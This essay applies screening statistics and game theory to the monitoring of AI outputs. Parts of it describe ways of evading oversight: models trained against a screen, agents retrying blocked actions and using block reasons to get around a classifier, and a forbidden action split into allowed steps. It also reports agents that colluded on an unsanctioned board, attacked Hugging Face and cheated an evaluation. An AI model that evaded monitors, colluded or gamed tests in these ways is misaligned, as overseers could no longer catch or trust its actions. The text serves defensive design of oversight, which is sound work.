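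In 2006, the Swedish county of Halland recorded an unexpected 25% fall in chlamydia. Two researchers retested samples with a method that detects a different gene, and 13% were positive only on the second test, according to *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology*. The county had a new variant of the bacterium, which lacked the stretch of DNA that two widely used tests targeted.

*Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden* (Herrmann, Törner and colleagues, 2008) then compared 12 counties. The variant caused 20% to 64% of cases in the eight counties that had used the two failing tests, and 7% to 19% in the four that had used another company's test. Sweden missed about 8,000 cases in 2006. Laboratories changed their methods, and reported cases rose from 32,555 in 2006 to 47,099 in 2007, which *Repeat infection with Chlamydia trachomatis* describes as a catch-up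 effect. In 2008, the makers of the two failing tests released tests with a second DNA target.

Before anyone discovered the variant, the only sign was a fall in positive results. Between 2004 and 2006, the share of positive tests fell from 7.8% to 6.7% in the counties with the failing tests, but hardly changed in the others. Similarly, when an AI screen starts to flag fewer outputs, the model may have improved or the screen may have become worse. A team can tell which only if some outputs also go through a different check.

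### Users and models that adapt

A user who wants harmful help can adapt faster than a bacterium, by rewording a blocked request within seconds and telling others what worked. Gemini's probe missed far more new jailbreaks than known ones. In December 2025, the UK government reported that testers at its AI Security Institute could still get past the safeguards of every system they had tried, but the time they needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations.

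Models can also adapt to a screen if developers train them against it. In the running example, the screen flags 90 of 100 faulty outputs. The developer might then penalise the model for every flag until none of its faulty outputs are flagged. This training may have removed those 90 faults, leaving only the ten that the screen always missed. Or the model may still make 100 faulty outputs, all in forms that the screen passes. Missed faults cost $20,000 in the first case and $200,000 in the second, but the flagged outputs look the same in both. Testing the screen on old faults can't distinguish the two cases either, because it still catches 90% of those.

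Choosing the model version that triggers the fewest flags has a similar effect, even without training against the screen. A developer should therefore keep at least one check out of both training and model selection. Even that check may become less useful as models become more capable. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines how oversight could weaken this way.

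### What random review adds

If people know that reviewers see only outputs above a fixed cut-off, they can avoid review by keeping their outputs below it. Suppose that whoever causes the 90 flagged faults learns to do this. Reviewers then spend $19,800 checking 990 sound outputs and catch no faults. The fault rate among the passed outputs rises from 0.11% to 1.1%. Checking a random tenth of the passed outputs would cost about $18,000, and a perfect reviewer would catch about ten faults, saving $20,000.

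Random review can also discourage people from trying. Game theorists study this with the inspection game. In its basic form, a user decides whether to cheat by submitting a harmful request, and a team decides whether to review it, without either knowing the other's choice. The user gains G if the request passes and loses L if a reviewer catches it. If the team reviews a random share q of requests and its reviewers miss nothing, cheating pays only when

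(1 − q)G > qL, or q < G / (G + L)

If cheating gains the user $100 and getting caught costs $900, the critical share is 10%. At our usual costs, a review is worthwhile for the team when the probability of cheating is above 1%, the lower edge of the review band.

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the team reviews every request, users stop cheating, so the team can save money by not reviewing, but then users gain by cheating again. In the only equilibrium, users cheat 1% of the time and the team reviews 10% of requests. This costs the team an average of $20 per request, the same as reviewing everything. A heavier penalty would not reduce cheating in this equilibrium, but it would let the team review fewer requests.

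The team does much better if it can commit to a review rate first. If it announces that it will review slightly more than 10% of requests, and users believe it, cheating is no longer worthwhile and the cost falls to about $2 per request. The promise is hard to keep because reviewers will then find almost nothing, and their work will look unnecessary. One reason to continue the reviews is that they can also serve as random audits of the screen.

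But deterrence fails against someone with disposable accounts, because when L is close to zero the team would have to review nearly everything. It can also cost too much when few people would cheat. If only one request in 10,000 comes from a potential cheater, the expected loss is 20 cents per request, less than the $2 that random review costs. The team should then reserve random review for the riskiest kinds of request.

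To slow the spread of parasites that evade a malaria test, Watson and colleagues suggest using different tests in the same population, so that a parasite missed by one test will probably face another in the next patient. Nobody has shown in the field that this works. An AI team could easily try the same approach by randomly assigning half its outputs to each of two screens that work differently. If a new kind of fault always passes the first screen and the second catches 80% of such faults, the team will catch 40% of them overall and notice the problem early.

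### Repeated attempts

A miss rate for one attempt says little about someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has a miss rate m and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes is

1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

Claude Code's two-stage check missed 17% of dangerous actions. At that rate, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets past the check is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. To keep that chance at 17% over ten attempts, the check could miss only 1.8% of individual attempts.

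Misses are probably not independent, because attempts at the same goal resemble one another. If the classifier misclassifies a deletion as authorised by the user, it will probably do so again when the agent rewrites the command, whereas if it detects the danger, it will probably block the rewritten command too. The table compares three assumptions, all with an average miss rate of 17%. In the middle column, the classifier misses 80% of attempts at a tenth of the dangerous goals and 10% of attempts at the rest.

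| Attempts | Independent | Some goals easier to hide | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 43% | 34% | 17% |
| 10 | 84% | 69% | 17% |
| 20 | 98% | 89% | 17% |

Repeated attempts are less risky when their goals differ, but the risk rises if the agent learns from earlier attempts. Claude Code gives reasons for its blocks, which could help a persistent agent get around them. If the miss rate rose from 17% on the first attempt to 30% on the second and 50% on the third, the agent would have a 71% chance of getting past the screen at least once.

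The best protection is to keep track of earlier blocks. If the first block ends the session, an agent can't try again, so its chance of getting a dangerous action through stays at 17%. But 0.4% of harmless actions are also blocked, so a session with 100 of them would have a 33% chance of ending early. Claude Code's limits, three blocks in a row or 20 in total, interrupt harmless work less but allow more attempts. A compromise is to assign later actions in the session a higher fault probability after each block, and to raise it more if the agent seems to be pursuing the same goal.

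### When one fault points to others

Outputs from one AI model come from the same weights, and often the same instructions, tools and source documents, so one cause can produce many faults at once. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. It adds that the agents had found a universal way to cheat in the evaluation within four hours. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of joining the attack, we would expect about 12 to have joined.

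Health services deal with clusters of infection by contact tracing, which is mandatory for chlamydia in Sweden. A confirmed case raises the probability that the patient's partners are infected, so they get a test even if they feel well. The contacts of a faulty AI output are other outputs from the same model version, prompt, tool or document, and any agents that could exchange messages with the agent that produced it.

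To calculate how much one confirmed fault should change the team's estimate, suppose that outputs come in batches of 1,000, each produced with one version of a prompt. In 99% of batches, 0.5% of the outputs are faulty. In the other 1%, a defective prompt makes half of the outputs faulty. The overall base rate is then almost exactly 1%, as in the running example.

A reviewer now finds a fault in a randomly chosen output. The probability that its batch is defective is

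(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005) = 50%

The discovery therefore raises the probability that another output from the batch is faulty from 1% to about 25% (half of 50% plus half of 0.5%).

Even outputs that the screen has cleared now need a review. With 90% sensitivity and specificity, a clear result divides the odds of a fault by nine, which lowers a 25% probability only to 3.6%. This is still above the 1% at which a perfect reviewer is worth the fee. If the screen also cleared the output in which the reviewer found the fault, it may be unable to detect this kind of fault at all, and its other clear results in the batch are even weaker evidence that an output is sound.

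The team can check outputs from the batch one at a time, chosen at random. If the next seven are all sound, the probability that each remaining output is faulty falls back below 1%. If the next one is faulty, the probability that the prompt is defective rises to 99%, and the team should stop the batch and correct the prompt.

The standard formula can therefore undervalue a review, because it includes only the saving on the output reviewed. By that formula, an average output in this example falls just short of justifying a review. But checking seven random outputs from every batch costs $140 and, if the prompt is defective, has a 99% chance of exposing it before its 500 faults cost $1 million. Since one batch in 100 is defective, these checks save more than $9,000 per batch on average, even after subtracting the cost of blocking sound outputs along with faulty ones.

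Clustering also makes audits less informative. WHO's malaria protocol recommends measuring how similar cases within an area are, because similar cases provide less information than independent ones. If a team audits m outputs from each batch and the correlation between faults in the same batch is ρ, then n audits are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 30 audits from each of ten batches and a correlation of 0.1, 300 audits are worth only 77. If all of them are clean, the team can rule out a fault rate above about 4%, instead of 1%. It is better to audit a few outputs from many batches than many outputs from a few.

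### Harm that cannot be undone

Expected cost is a good guide when losses are small enough to average out. A team that loses $2,000 on one missed fault can recover it through savings on later outputs. The same calculation may not work for a rare, irreversible harm, such as many deaths or the permanent loss of a country's medical records.

Suppose an AI action could do $1 billion of irreversible damage. If a review costs $20, the lower edge of the review band is a fault probability of one in 50 million. Nobody can check whether a screen is calibrated at such low probabilities, because that would take about 150 million audits with no faults found. An estimate of one in ten million would justify a review and one in 100 million would not, but no available evidence can show which estimate is right.

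Small risks also accumulate. If each of a million actions independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one is 63%. A team that assesses each action separately may approve them all without considering whether the total risk is acceptable.

These are arguments for a hard rule, such as requiring a person's approval before an agent deletes the only copy of customer data. The rule depends on what an action can do, so it doesn't require an uncertain estimate of how likely the action is to go wrong. An agent can't get around it by making the action look safe to the screen. The rule also preserves the option of acting later, which is valuable if waiting does little harm and new information may arrive.

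The argument against hard rules is that they still put a price on preventing a disaster, but hide it. Almost any action has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster, so a rule against every such chance would block almost everything. The designer has to choose how much risk to allow, and that choice implies a price. If a rule blocks 10,000 sound actions for every disaster it prevents, and each blocked action costs $100, the rule is worthwhile only if a disaster costs more than $1 million. Blocking an action can also do irreversible harm, for instance by delaying a security fix during an attack.

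A rule that requires human approval also depends on the reviewer's judgment. The testers in Anthropic's study refused just 13.6% of dangerous commands, so sending an irreversible action to a tired reviewer could leave most of the danger in place. An agent may also split a forbidden action into several steps that are each allowed.

Hard rules make most sense for a short list of actions that are easy to recognise, seldom necessary and impossible to undo. For everything else, a rough estimate of what the harm would cost is better than none, provided the team adds up the risk over all the actions it expects to approve. Making the harm reversible is often the cheapest solution. If a system keeps deleted data for 30 days, a wrong deletion might cost $2,000 instead of $2 million. A perfect $20 review is then worth its cost only if the probability of a fault is at least one in 100, rather than one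 in 100,000.
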